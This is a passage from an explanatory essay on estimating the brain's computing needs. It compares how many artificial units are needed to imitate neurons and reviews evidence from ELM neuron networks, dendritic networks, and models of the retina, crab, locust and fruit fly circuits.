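The second computer can imitate a smooth wave by shifting several square waves by different amounts and adding them into a staircase that follows the curve. With these two methods, the number of units needed depends on how much of the variance the copy has to capture:

| Variance captured | Smooth units to imitate one square unit | Square units to imitate one smooth unit |
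|---|---|---|
| 81% | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 21 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 203 | 29 |

If difficulty of imitation measured power, then at 99% accuracy a square unit would be 21 times as powerful as a smooth one, and a smooth unit would also be 10 times as powerful as a square one, which is impossible. The numbers show how poorly the two shapes fit each other and how quickly the last few percent of accuracy can increase the number of units needed. Irving wasn't sure how much a reversed test would lower the figure of 1,000, but he thought it could easily be a factor of ten.

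He also objected that the factor might not stay the same for a whole network of neurons. He saw no reason to think that imitating a million neurons would take a million times as many units as imitating one, and he said it was easy to construct cases in which the factor shrinks towards one as the network grows.

The waves can behave this way too. Ten square waves with the right heights and shifts add up to a staircase that is 99% the same as a smooth wave. If the rest of the machine uses only their total, one smooth unit can replace all ten. Imitating each square wave separately, to the same accuracy, would take 210 smooth units.

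The saving in a brain would depend on whether other cells respond to the combined activity of many neurons whose peculiarities cancel out. Druckmann knew of no result showing that they do, and the Jerusalem study imitated only one cell at a time, so its results can't show whether they do. St Jules had thought of both problems himself, and by the end of the discussion he had lowered his guess from as much as 1,000 to about 10, though he described his view as mostly intuition.

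### Other imitators, other answers

Earlier researchers had imitated detailed neuron models with much smaller networks, but they were trying to predict less. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel imitated a model of a pyramidal neuron with a two-layer network, in which the first layer stood for the dendritic branches and the second for the cell body. They predicted the cell's average firing rate and ignored the timing of its spikes. According to Carlsmith's summary, the two-layer network explained 94% of the variance across very varied inputs, while a one-layer network, essentially a point neuron, explained 82%.

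In 2018, Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues had even more success with a simple imitator. They gave input patterns like those in a living brain to a model of a pyramidal neuron from layers 2 and 3, and predicted its voltage. The imitator added up all the inputs and passed the total through a single nonlinear function, and its predictions were over 90% accurate.

We can't compare these percentages directly, because the studies used different cells and predicted different things. But even for the 2003 cell alone, someone who is satisfied with 82% will conclude that it is a point neuron, while someone who wants 94% will conclude that it has a layer of subunits in its dendrites. We can't tell from either number how accurate a replacement would have to be for the brain to keep working.

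In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) used a different method to imitate the same target to the same accuracy, an AUC of about 0.991. They trained their imitators on data that Beniaguev and colleagues had released so that others could look for smaller networks. They suspected that the original network needed so many parameters because convolution is poorly suited to imitating neurons. A convolutional network keeps no running summary of the past, so it has to process the recent inputs again every millisecond. A neuron doesn't have to do this, because its voltages and chemical concentrations still reflect what happened earlier.

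The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron is a model that imitates a biological neuron using a small set of memory units whose values fade at different rates. Every millisecond, a network with one hidden layer takes in the synaptic inputs and the current memories and calculates how the memories should change. A weighted sum of the memories then gives the probability of a spike. A second version, the Branch-ELM, first adds up the inputs on each stretch of dendrite and passes only the totals to the network.

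| Imitator of the same simulated cell | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network | about 10 million |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 |
| Branch-ELM neuron | 8,104 |

An even smaller Branch-ELM, with 5,329 parameters, also passed the threshold. It had 15 memory units and 30 hidden units, so counting artificial neurons would give an estimate of 45 for the cell instead of 1,000.

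If each parameter of the 8,104-parameter version takes about two FLOPs per millisecond, one cell needs 1.6e7 FLOP/s and a brain of 1e11 cells needs 1.6e18 FLOP/s. This is still 16 times the top of Carlsmith's range, but less than a thousandth of the higher estimate of 2e21 FLOP/s. Both estimates are based on imitating the same simulated cell, so at least 99.9% of the compute in the higher one came from the choice of imitator. The result also supports Byrnes's objection to the two factors for time in Dettmers's estimate.

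However, the ELM neuron doesn't show that the cell is a point neuron. When Spieler and colleagues removed the hidden layer, so that the inputs could no longer combine in nonlinear ways, the predictions became much worse. An accurate copy also needed between 10 and 20 memory units, whereas a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has only one, its voltage. The small size of the Branch-ELM depended on information about which synapses were neighbours, and the model did worse when the researchers ignored this. With that information, it could simply add up the inputs on each branch before doing anything nonlinear. This fits the picture of a dendritic tree as a moderate number of subunits, each of which applies a fairly simple function to the sum of its inputs.

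If 8,104 parameters reproduce the cell's output well enough for the brain's purposes, then what the cell contributes through those signals can be computed with no more than 8,104 parameters. This limit applies to the simulated cell, and to a real one only if the simulation is good. Beniaguev and colleagues had said that the size of their network was only an upper bound on the cell's complexity, and that their training might have missed much smaller networks. Spieler and colleagues found one within three years.

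### Are human neurons more powerful than rat neurons?

Comparing different cells with the same imitator avoids some of these problems, since a poor match between neurons and convolutional networks should affect all the cells in a similar way. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, made a comparison of this kind. Beniaguev, Segev and London were among them. They kept the network at three layers of 128 units, trained it separately on 12 models of human neurons and 12 of rat neurons, and measured how badly it did on each. They converted the AUC into a Functional Complexity Index:

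$$\text{FCI} = \frac{\log_{10}\big(1000\,(1-\text{AUC})\big)}{\log_{10}\big(1000\,(1-0.9)\big)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10}\big(1000\,(1-\text{AUC})\big)$$

A cell scores 0 if the network reaches an AUC of 0.999, and 1 if it reaches only 0.9. The human cells averaged 0.38 and the rat cells 0.22. The two groups didn't overlap. On the researchers' Hugging Face data page, *FCI neuron TCNs*, the lowest human score is 0.31 and the highest rat score is 0.25. The averages correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997, so the network fell short of a perfect AUC of 1 by about twice as much for the human cells.

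Aizenbud and colleagues traced the difference to two causes. Human neurons have larger dendritic trees, and total dendritic area accounted for 74% of the variance in the index. The human models also had stronger synapses with a steeper NMDA response, based on measurements from human tissue. When the researchers gave every cell rat synapses, the human cells still scored higher, but by less.

The ranking doesn't seem to depend on the exact size of the network. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares one human and one rat neuron, and reports lower accuracy on the human cell at every network depth tested. The names of the neuron models on the data page describe the dendrites as passive, which means that they lack the voltage-dependent channels that produce calcium spikes. The comparison therefore left out the spikes that shrink as the input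 grows, which Gidon and colleagues found in human dendrites. Adding them might widen the gap between the two cells.

The final version of the study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026. In the university's announcement, *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power of a Single Brain Cell*, Steigman (2026) wrote that the harder a neuron is for an artificial network to imitate, the more computing power it has. She also suggested that the result might help explain human intelligence.

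The index alone can't support that rule. A cell that ignored its inputs and fired at random would compute nothing, but no network could predict its spikes, so its AUC would be 0.5 and its index would be 1.35, far above that of any human neuron in the study. The simulated neurons aren't random, but a cell's output can depend on its inputs in very intricate ways and still be no more useful than the hurricane in Carlsmith's example. An index of computing power would have to separate complexity that a brain can use from complexity that only makes prediction harder.

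Some other measures come closer to capturing computing power because they are based on what a cell could learn or do. Aizenbud and colleagues cite a 2001 study in which Poirazi and Mel found that more branches and stronger dendritic nonlinearities let a model neuron remember more. They also cite a 2018 study which found that human neurons have more dendritic subunits that can act independently than rodent neurons do. These results make it more plausible that the extra difficulty of imitating human cells reflects extra capacity. But they don't show that the brain uses this capacity, or rule out that a few additional simple neurons could provide it just as well.

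In comments to Quanta Magazine on the original study, Zador called it an open question whether units this complex have any computational advantage. The answer depends on what a network of such units can do, so imitating single cells more precisely won't settle it. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) have since built whole networks of ELM neurons, where they can vary the complexity of each unit and measure how well the network performs.

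## Do networks do better when each unit is more complex?

If a neuron's complexity is useful, a network of complex units should do a task better than a network of simple units that uses the same computing resources. This is a more direct test than imitation because it measures performance on the task. Researchers don't have to decide how closely one cell's spikes should match another's, and complexity that only makes a cell hard to predict won't improve performance.

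The networks being compared have to use the same total resources, because making every unit more complex nearly always helps. The extra resources could have been used for more units instead, and the test is meant to find out which would have helped more.

### What "equal cost" means

Two networks have equal parameters if training can adjust the same number of values in each. They have equal FLOPs if they do the same amount of arithmetic for each input. Networks with equal parameters often have equal FLOPs, since an ordinary unit uses each weight once per step. But a convolutional network uses each weight many times, and a program that skips silent inputs leaves many weights unused. Equal wiring means the same total length of connections, or sometimes the same number of signals sent between units. Energy use depends on all of these and on the hardware.

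Suppose ten simple units each send their output across a network, while a single neuron has ten branches that do the same sums but adds up their results before sending anything. Both use the same weights and nearly the same arithmetic, but the neuron sends one signal instead of ten. At equal parameters or equal FLOPs, we expect the ten separate units to do at least as well, because they pass on more information. The neuron could be the better choice if the network has to limit how many signals it sends.

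### Networks of Expressive Leaky Memory neurons

In their 2026 study, Spieler and colleagues built networks from a modified version of the ELM neuron, the compact model that had imitated a rat cell. At each time step t, every neuron does five calculations:

$$
\begin{aligned}
b_t &= c \cdot \text{branchsum}(w_s \odot z_t)\\
\Delta m_t &= \tanh\big(\text{MLP}(b_t,\ \kappa_m \odot m_{t-1})\big)\\
m_t &= \kappa_m \odot m_{t-1} + (1-\kappa_\lambda)\odot \Delta m_t\\
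r_t &= \kappa_r\, r_{t-1} + (1-\kappa_r)\, w_r \cdot m_t\\
a_t &= \text{ReLU}(\theta + w_r \cdot m_t - r_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The neuron multiplies its inputs z by their synaptic weights and adds them up within each branch (⊙ means multiplying two lists item by item, and c is a fixed scale). A small network with one hidden layer, the MLP, uses the branch totals and the neuron's faded memories to calculate how the memories m should change. The function tanh keeps each change between −1 and 1. Each memory then keeps its own fraction κ of its old value and adds its share of the change.

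The last two lines produce the output. The neuron combines its memories into one number, subtracts a running average r of that number, and adds a constant θ. It outputs the result if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Subtracting the average prevents the network from falling silent or oscillating uncontrollably, so Spieler and colleagues could train networks of very different sizes in the same way.

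They varied the number of neurons N, the number of internal parameters per neuron $k_e$, and the number of input connections per neuron $k_c$. The layer's total budget is

$$P = N\,(k_e + k_c)$$

They mostly changed $k_e$ by changing the number of memory units, and the hidden layer grew with that number. Their standard network for text had 1,024 neurons, each with 15 memory units, 30 hidden units and 750 weighted connections. The units gave each neuron about 2,460 internal parameters in addition to its connection weights, so the layer had 3.29 million parameters in total.

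One task was to add two spoken digits. The network received the recordings as spikes on 700 channels, modelled on the inner ear, and had to give the sum of the digits after 1,000 time steps. Guessing would be right about 5% of the time. Networks with about 150 neurons, or with about 10 memory units per neuron, came close to 83%, the best accuracy previously reported.

The other task was to predict each character of 100 million bytes of Wikipedia text from the characters before it. Spieler and colleagues scored the networks in bits per character, where lower is better. A network that treated all 204 symbols as equally likely would score about 7.7, and the standard network scored 1.65.

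### The best allocation

More neurons, more complex neurons and more connections each improved the results. When the budget was fixed, so that more of one meant less of another, the best networks were in the middle of the range. Networks of many very simple neurons or a few very complex ones did much worse. On the text task, the best allocation at one budget was 512 neurons with 15 memory units each. With four times the budget, it was 1,024 neurons with 25 memory units each, which doubles the number of neurons and roughly doubles the internal parameters of each one.

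When the networks had 1,024 neurons and a fixed number of parameters per neuron, they did best with about 1,024 connections per neuron. Once the neurons had enough connections to the incoming text, nearly all further improvement came from adding connections between neurons.

The trade-off looked almost the same when Spieler and colleagues held FLOPs equal instead of parameters. When they gave every network nine hours of training time, the best neurons were more complex, because graphics processors do a few large matrix operations faster than many small ones. Because this advantage comes from the hardware, it doesn't mean that complex neurons compute more efficiently in general.

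Spieler and colleagues explain the trade-off by treating each neuron's output as a useful signal plus an error. They estimate the information in the whole layer as

$$I = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2\!\big(1 + s\,i^{-\beta}\big), \qquad s = \min\!\big((\gamma k_e)^{\alpha},\ 1/q_\infty\big)$$

The signal-to-error ratio, s, grows with the neuron's internal parameters up to a ceiling. The exponent β describes how much the neurons' signals overlap, so a larger β means each extra neuron adds less. On the text task, separate measurements gave α = 0.072, β = 1.17, γ = 1/225 and $q_\infty$ = 0.726.

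With these values, adding neurons and making each neuron more complex both have strongly diminishing returns. Raising a neuron's internal parameters from 225 to 2,460 improves its signal-to-error ratio by only 19%, and the 512th term of the sum is about a thousandth of the first. In the network of 512 neurons with 15 memory units, doubling the number of neurons raises I by about 6% and doubles the total number of parameters. Doubling each neuron's internal parameters instead raises I by about 5% and increases the total by 77%. The gain per added parameter is about the same either way, as it should be at the best allocation.

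Spieler and colleagues then set the scale of the formula using results from one budget and predicted the results at the others. The predictions correlated at 0.98 with the measured scores. However, the formula leaves out how the neurons are wired together and how training works, and the researchers say the exact values of α and β aren't reliable.

### Where cortical neurons fall

In 2023, Spieler and colleagues needed between 10 and 20 memory units to imitate the rat neuron accurately. The best neurons in the text networks had about as many, with 15 at the smaller budget and 25 at the larger one. This similarity suggests, but does not prove, that evolution and the experiment reached the same optimum.

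The match is weak evidence because the best number of memory units per neuron changes with the size of the network. A wider search produced a rule that worked well on both tasks, in which this number grows with the square root of the number of neurons. For the networks in the study, the rule gives 4 to 8 memory units per neuron for adding digits and 11 to 20 for predicting text. For the 19 billion neurons of the human cortex, it would give tens of thousands. Spieler and colleagues don't expect the rule to hold that far. They think it would stop at about 70 memory units on the text task, where a neuron with a single output can't be made any more accurate, but they haven't tested it up to that point.

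Making each neuron more complex improves a network only up to a point. In networks of 1,024 neurons that processed text, results stopped improving at about 20,000 internal parameters per neuron. When the neurons could only send a spike or nothing, as most cortical cells do, the limit was about 6,700, which corresponds to 30 memory units. A neuron as complex as the simulated rat cell is below both limits, so a network can use that much complexity. This counts against the view that a single cell's complexity must be wasted.

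It doesn't follow that the rat's cortex uses it. Training adjusted every internal parameter of every ELM neuron for the task, and about three-quarters of each standard neuron's parameters are internal. Beniaguev and colleagues assume that a real neuron learns only by changing its synapses, and that the rest of its input-output behaviour is fixed. If so, a cortical neuron could be as complex as an ELM neuron but much less adaptable.

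The study also compared ELM neurons with other ELM neurons, not with the best networks engineers can build from simple units. Each "complex" neuron in the standard network is a bundle of 45 simple units that share one output, so the experiment mainly tested how large these bundles should be. Spieler and colleagues cite a score of 0.97 on the same text for a Transformer, the type of network behind language models, but it was much larger than any of their networks.

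They also trained small Transformers to compare having many attention heads, the components that pick out relevant earlier text, with having larger ones. Heads of about 16 dimensions did best at every budget, and a larger budget was better used for more heads than for larger ones. An attention head outputs a list of numbers, which may be why the heads overlapped much less than the neurons did. The advantage of making neurons more complex as a network grows could therefore depend on each neuron having only one output, a restriction that machines don't need to have.

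### Can one neuron recognise handwritten digits?

Researchers could also test whether a neuron's complexity is useful by giving a single neuron a demanding task. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed using their seven-layer imitation to work out how to make a cortical neuron classify handwritten digits or sequences of sounds. They reasoned that if a seven-layer network can do the task and the neuron is equivalent to such a network, the neuron might be able to do it too.

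Carlsmith's report, on the website of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), agrees that success would be very strong evidence that neurons are complex. But Christiano told Carlsmith that he was very sceptical that one cortical neuron could classify digits. The network that imitates a neuron may be able to do many things that the neuron can't, as with the supercomputer in Carlsmith's hurricane example. There is a specific reason to expect this gap here, because an engineer who trains the seven-layer network on digits can adjust all of its roughly 9 million weights, while learning in the simulated neuron could adjust only its 1,278 synapses.

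Spieler and colleagues trained a single ELM neuron on Pathfinder-X, a harder task than recognising digits, in which a network reads an image as a sequence of about 16,000 pixels and decides whether a path connects two points. The neuron was right more than 70% of the time, while many Transformers didn't learn the task at all. However, it had more memory units than an ELM neuron needs to imitate the rat cell, and training could again adjust everything inside it.

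Jones and Kording (2020), in *Can Single Neurons Solve MNIST?*, tested a model neuron with a more realistic shape, a branching tree in which every junction combines two signals and applies a simple nonlinear function. An image of 1,024 pixels enters at the tips of the branches, and ten layers of junctions reduce it to one output. Since a neuron either fires or doesn't, they had the model distinguish only two classes at a time, and chose the pair in each dataset that a linear classifier found hardest to separate. Because an axon often makes several synapses on the same cell, they also tested neurons made of up to 32 such trees, all receiving the same image.

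The table shows the average accuracy on three of the seven datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs.

| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 87.5% | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| One tree | 92.2% | 79.0% | 56.1% |
| Ordinary network with as many parameters as one tree | 95.5% | 82.6% | 55.9% |
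| 32 trees | 96.4% | 83.0% | 57.8% |
| Ordinary network with as many parameters as 32 trees | 97.0% | 82.9% | 56.5% |

Jones and Kording use the linear classifier to represent a point neuron, and conclude that nonlinear dendrites could let one neuron do tasks that people had assumed needed many. The tree beat the linear classifier on six of the seven datasets. But each trial used only a tenth of the training images. For the digits, that is about a thousand examples for 1,024 pixels. Their type of linear classifier can do badly with so few examples, so a well-trained point neuron might have come closer to the tree.

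The tree does less well against an ordinary network with about the same number of parameters. The network in the third row has 2,050 parameters to the tree's 2,047, but just three artificial neurons, two in its hidden layer and one at the output. It did significantly better than the tree on five datasets, and the difference on the other two was not significant. This fits Zador's view that a handful of artificial neurons could do what one biological neuron does.

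The version with 32 trees did about as well as an ordinary network of the same size, but it is a less plausible neuron. It has 32,768 synapses, more than three times the upper estimate for an average neuron. It also receives each input 32 times, whereas Jones and Kording cite about four synapses from one axon onto one cell. Their model allows negative weights between parts of the dendrite, which real dendrites can't have. Its accuracy also fell when they scrambled the order of the pixels.

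Separating two digits isn't a demanding task if a linear classifier can do it 87.5% of the time. The test Beniaguev and colleagues proposed would be more convincing if it used all ten digits and included a comparison with a well-trained point neuron that has the same number of synapses.

### How artificial dendrites save parameters

Networks of dendritic units have compared more favorably with ordinary networks than Jones and Kording's single tree did. *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning* (Chavlis and Poirazi, 2024) describes networks with one hidden layer of dendrites and another of cell bodies. Each dendrite is an ordinary artificial unit, but it connects to only one cell body. In most versions, it also receives only part of the image, either random pixels or a small patch.

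They compared these networks with ordinary ones in which every unit connects to everything in the layer before it. On Fashion-MNIST, the dendritic network that worked with small patches matched the best ordinary network with less than a tenth as many parameters. Across this and five other image datasets, the reduction in parameters ranged from about 10-fold to about 1,000-fold. The best dendritic networks were also slightly more accurate, and the ordinary networks were more likely to overfit, learning details of the training images that don't carry over to new ones.

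The dendritic networks were still more efficient on two harder versions of the task. In one, Chavlis and Poirazi added random noise to the images. In the other, they trained the networks on one class of clothing at a time, which tends to make ordinary networks forget the earlier classes.

The researchers changed one feature at a time to find out where the savings came from. When every dendrite received the whole image, the dendritic network overfitted less but needed at least as many parameters as before. When the units of an ordinary network received only part of the image, it became more efficient, though still less so than the dendritic one. The networks that came closest to the dendritic ones had the same restricted inputs, but random sparse connections in place of the dendritic tree. The dendritic networks still had a smaller advantage over these.

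Much of the saving therefore seems to come from leaving out connections that an image classifier doesn't need. A unit that reads all 784 pixels of a clothing picture needs 784 weights, while one that reads a 16-pixel patch needs only 16. An engineer can remove those connections without making any unit more like a neuron.

### Equal parameters, less wiring

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, tried to separate the effect of dendrites from that of having fewer connections. Poirazi worked on this study too. The team started with ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, and trained it on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Then they replaced its point neurons with neurons that have K branches, each of which applies its own nonlinear function before the neuron adds up the results.

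A layer of D point neurons that receives D inputs has D² weights. If each neuron has K branches, and every branch receives all the inputs, the layer has the same number of weights when it has D/√K neurons:

$$K \times \left(\frac{D}{\sqrt{K}}\right)^2 = D^2$$

With 16 branches per neuron, the layer needs a quarter as many neurons. The comparison is at equal parameters and roughly equal FLOPs.

The dendritic networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones, as long as they kept at least a quarter as many neurons as the original ResNet-18. The result was similar after Wu and colleagues removed 85% of the weights from both types of network, and they report the same pattern for speech recognition and Transformers. They conclude that dendritic nonlinearities add little or nothing to what a network can learn for its size. They think earlier studies found an advantage mainly because the dendritic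 networks in those studies had sparser connections.

This seems to conflict with the ELM results, in which simple neurons did much worse at the same budget, possibly because ELM neurons have memory as well as branches and both ELM tasks depend on remembering earlier inputs. A photograph has no earlier inputs, and the units that Wu and colleagues used have no memory. The dendrites in their study might matter more in a task that depends on timing.

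The dendritic networks did reduce communication, since a quarter as many neurons send a quarter as many signals to the next layer. To estimate how much wire this would save in a brain, Wu and colleagues scattered synapses at random and linked each axon's targets with the shortest possible tree. On a flat surface, the tree's length grows with the square root of the number of synapses. With 16 branches per neuron, there are a quarter as many axons, and each needs twice as much wire to reach four times as many synapses, so the total length is halved. In three dimensions, the saving is about 37%. These figures exclude the wiring inside the dendrites.

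A brain could save a lot of energy by communicating less. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that the human cortex uses 35 times as much energy for communication as for computation. Evolution could therefore have favoured neurons with complicated dendrites because they need fewer long axons, even if they do no more useful work per FLOP than simple neurons.

Moving data takes a lot of energy on a chip as well. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take about 64,000 times as much. Synapses store their strengths where they are used, but a chip usually has to fetch its weights from memory, and a dendritic network has as many weights to fetch as an ordinary network with the same number of parameters. The dendritic design mainly reduces the number of intermediate results the chip has to move, which helps most when the chip processes many inputs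 together.

A design that suits a brain with limited energy and wiring may not suit a chip. In Wu and colleagues' networks, one neuron with 16 branches performed as well as four point neurons with the same total number of weights. An engineer who can send four signals instead of one can use the point neurons without losing accuracy or adding much arithmetic.

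## Circuits whose task is known, and how much detail they needed

Networks of artificial dendrites and ELM neurons do tasks that engineers chose for them, so their results don't show which details matter in a real brain. A few real circuits allow a more direct test. If researchers know what a circuit does for the animal, as Marder does for the crab's stomach circuit, they can build a simplified model and check whether it still does the job.

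### The retina

The retina is a thin sheet of neural tissue in the eye. About 100 million photoreceptors respond to light, and two more layers of cells process their signals. The last layer contains the retinal ganglion cells, whose roughly one million axons form the optic nerve. Carlsmith gave the retina special attention because researchers know broadly what it does, can control the light that enters it and can record the spikes that leave it.

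The simplest successful models replace everything between the light and a ganglion cell's spikes with one filter and one nonlinear function:

$$r(t) = f\Big(\sum_{x}\sum_{\tau} k(x,\tau)\, s(x,\,t-\tau)\Big)$$

Here, s is the brightness at point x, k is the weight the cell gives to that point's brightness τ milliseconds ago, and f converts the total into a firing rate r. This is an artificial neuron whose inputs include brightness values from the recent past. It has no ion channels, dendrites or intermediate cells.

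Researchers judge these models against the cell's own repeatability, meaning how closely its responses to the same film match. Carlsmith collected these results, among others:

| Model | Retina | Stimulus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter (2001) | salamander and rabbit | random flicker | about as close to the real spikes as repeated recordings are to each other |
| Filter (2016) | not specified | natural film | correlation of 0.80; repeats correlate at 0.85 to 0.90 |
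| Two-layer recurrent network (2017) | primate | natural images | 80% of the explainable variance |
| Three-layer convolutional network (2019) | salamander | natural images | correlation above 0.7; repeats correlate at 0.8 |

A correlation of 0.80 looks nearly perfect beside a repeatability of 0.85, but a model can do better than the cell's own repeats. Suppose each response is a repeatable part plus fresh noise, and two responses to the same film correlate at ρ. A model that predicted the repeatable part exactly would correlate with a single response at √ρ, which is higher than ρ because only one of the two signals is noisy. A model with correlation c therefore captures this share of the repeatable variance:

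$$\text{share captured} = \frac{c^2}{\rho}$$

If the correlations in the table refer to single responses, the 2016 filter captured 71% to 75% of what it could have captured, and the 2019 network captured at least 61%. Both missed a good deal of what the cell does reliably.

We can't rank the models from the table, because the animals and films differ. But on the same recordings, the 2017 recurrent networks consistently made better predictions than filter models for a natural film that was new to them. Filters do well on flicker and other artificial patterns, but some of what they leave out affects the response to natural scenes.

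The missing part may be in the circuit rather than inside any single neuron. A ganglion cell's response to light depends on three layers of cells, so a model may need several layers even if every cell in the retina is a point neuron. The Jerusalem group, by contrast, needed seven layers to imitate one cell.

The computation needed per cell also depends on how many cells a network imitates together. The 2019 network takes about 2e10 FLOPs to predict one second of a single ganglion cell's output, roughly what the Jerusalem network uses for its cell. But most of that computation is in the early layers, which many ganglion cells can share. Stephen Baccus, who worked on the network, could imagine extending it to 2,500 cells, which would bring the total to 2.24e10 FLOPs, or about 1e7 per cell. This roughly 2,000-fold reduction per cell is the kind of large saving Irving predicted for models that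 imitate many neurons at once.

Even the better models cover only part of what the retina does. Researchers trained the two deep networks on black-and-white images no more than 50 pixels across and left out adaptation to changes in lighting. The retina has to adapt because daylight and darkness differ in brightness by a factor of about a billion, though the neuroscientist Markus Meister thinks a model with three variables could capture this. The retina also anticipates the path of moving objects, signals when an expected flash doesn't come, and suppresses vision while the eye jumps. The networks predict each cell's activity separately, although the brain may use correlations between cells.

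An artificial retina that restored normal sight would show that such models are good enough. According to the Stanford Artificial Retina Project, no blind patient would give up a cane or guide dog for an existing implant. Meister blames this on the difficulty of connecting a device to individual fibres of the optic nerve, not on the computation. If he is right, the poor performance of implants is little evidence that the models are too simple.

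### The rhythm of a crab's stomach

The roughly 30 neurons that Marder studies produce rhythms that drive the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. She and her collaborators have reproduced these rhythms with Hodgkin-Huxley-type models in which each neuron has a single voltage, so the cells' branching shape isn't needed to produce the rhythms.

In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Marder tested how precise the details had to be. They simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of the circuit, varying the strengths of the synapses and the properties of the cells, and found that very different combinations produced very similar rhythms. Carlsmith takes this to suggest that a replacement needn't copy any particular set of values. He also suspects that a program could produce the rhythm without modelling neurons at all. A loop that switched three outputs on and off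 in the right order would take a few operations per cycle, whereas simulating a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron takes about 1.2 million FLOPs per second.

The 20 million versions used the same kind of model with different values, so they don't show that any of the components are dispensable. A modeller who knows only the rhythm can't tell which combination of values the animal has, and two combinations that match under one set of conditions could behave differently under another. The crab's circuit has to cope with such changes, and *BI 130 Eve Marder* (2022), a Brain Inspired podcast episode about her research, describes it as working under a remarkable diversity of conditions.

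Marder says most computational models can't change pace as smoothly as the animal does, and a simple loop that kept one rhythm going would have the same fault. Replacing the neurons with a model that fixes this needn't take much computation. A model with eight types of voltage-dependent channel has four times as many as the basic Hodgkin-Huxley model and might take about four times the computation. Finding the right values for all the channels is harder.

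### A locust neuron that multiplies

A locust jumps out of the way when something approaches it on a collision course. One large neuron in its visual system, the lobula giant movement detector, responds strongly to such objects. In the usual description, its firing rate R depends on the angle θ that the object takes up in the locust's view and on the speed θ′ at which that angle is growing:

$$R = \theta' \, e^{-\alpha\theta}$$

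As the object approaches, θ′ rises and the second factor falls, so the firing rate reaches a peak and then drops. For an object approaching at constant speed, the peak comes when θ equals 2 arctan(1/α), whatever the object's size or speed. The peak therefore marks when the image reaches a fixed size, which could help the locust time its escape.

Neurons can add and subtract currents fairly easily, but this formula requires multiplication. Researchers think the cell gets around the problem with logarithms:

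$$\log R = \log\theta' - \alpha\theta$$

On this account, excitation represents the logarithm of the image's speed, and inhibition represents the image's size. The dendrites subtract the second from the first, and spike generation reverses the logarithm. Carlsmith cites the neuron as an example of complicated biophysics carrying out mathematical operations that a computer could do directly.

Both sides of the dispute can use this example. A unit that only added up its raw inputs and compared the total with a threshold wouldn't multiply, so the cell's dendrites and channels matter to its task. But once a program has θ and θ′, it can calculate the firing rate in a few operations. Someone who didn't know the formula might simulate the whole dendritic tree to get the same answer. The shortcut works because the cell has a specialised job that researchers can describe in one line, and many neurons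 may not have such a job.

### Models built from the fly's wiring diagram

Researchers can now map every neuron and synapse in a fruit fly's brain from electron microscope images of very thin slices. This map, called a connectome, shows which cells connect but not how each cell responds to its inputs. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) tested how much they could learn from the map alone.

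The researchers simulated about 127,400 neurons, joined by some 50 million synapses, as leaky integrate-and-fire units. Every unit had the same threshold and resting voltage, and the model left out the neurons' shapes. The number of synapses between two cells set the strength of their connection, and each cell's predicted neurotransmitter determined whether it excited or inhibited others. The researchers took the other values from earlier work, except for one free parameter, the effect of a single synapse on the receiving cell's voltage.

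One test involved feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When Shiu and colleagues activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every run. After they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one of 100 runs, so the pattern of wiring was clearly responsible for the result.

They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model had predicted that 11 of these types would cause movement, and 10 did. It had predicted no movement from the other 95, but four of them caused it. That makes 101 correct predictions out of 106, but someone who always predicted no movement would have got 92 right. The model's more impressive result is that it found 10 of the 14 types that caused movement, with only one false alarm.

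Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% were correct. Excluding the 106 in the light experiment, 84% were correct. Some of the correct predictions were surprising. Earlier research had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would discourage feeding, though not enough to overcome a strong taste of sugar, and experiments confirmed both predictions.

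The model also did well on antennal grooming. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same cell in the grooming circuit, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate that cell, and recordings confirmed this. In the simulation, inhibition from three other neurons limited the second group's effect, which could not be inferred from the direct connections alone.

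Shiu and colleagues trace the model's errors mainly to missing background activity and missing chemistry, rather than to its treatment of dendrites. The simulated neurons are silent until something excites them, so a cell that works by inhibiting another inhibitory cell has no effect unless the second cell is already active. This may be why the model missed a feeding neuron called Phantom. It also missed Usnea, which probably signals with neuropeptides, chemicals that the model omits. The researchers expect that modeling each neuron's shape better might also improve accuracy.

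Most of these tests checked whether one cell would drive another, or whether the animal would move. Shiu and colleagues warn that the model's firing rates are unlikely to be right and that it may reproduce exact timing poorly. The model is good evidence that simple units can carry a signal along the correct route through a brain, but a fly also has to control how far and how fast it moves.

### Training a model of the fly's eye

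Detecting motion depends more on timing, because the circuit has to compare what the eye sees now with what it saw a moment ago. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues modeled this task with 45,669 neurons of 64 types. The model neurons had voltages that leaked away over time, but they didn't fire spikes, since many neurons in the early part of the fly's visual system don't.

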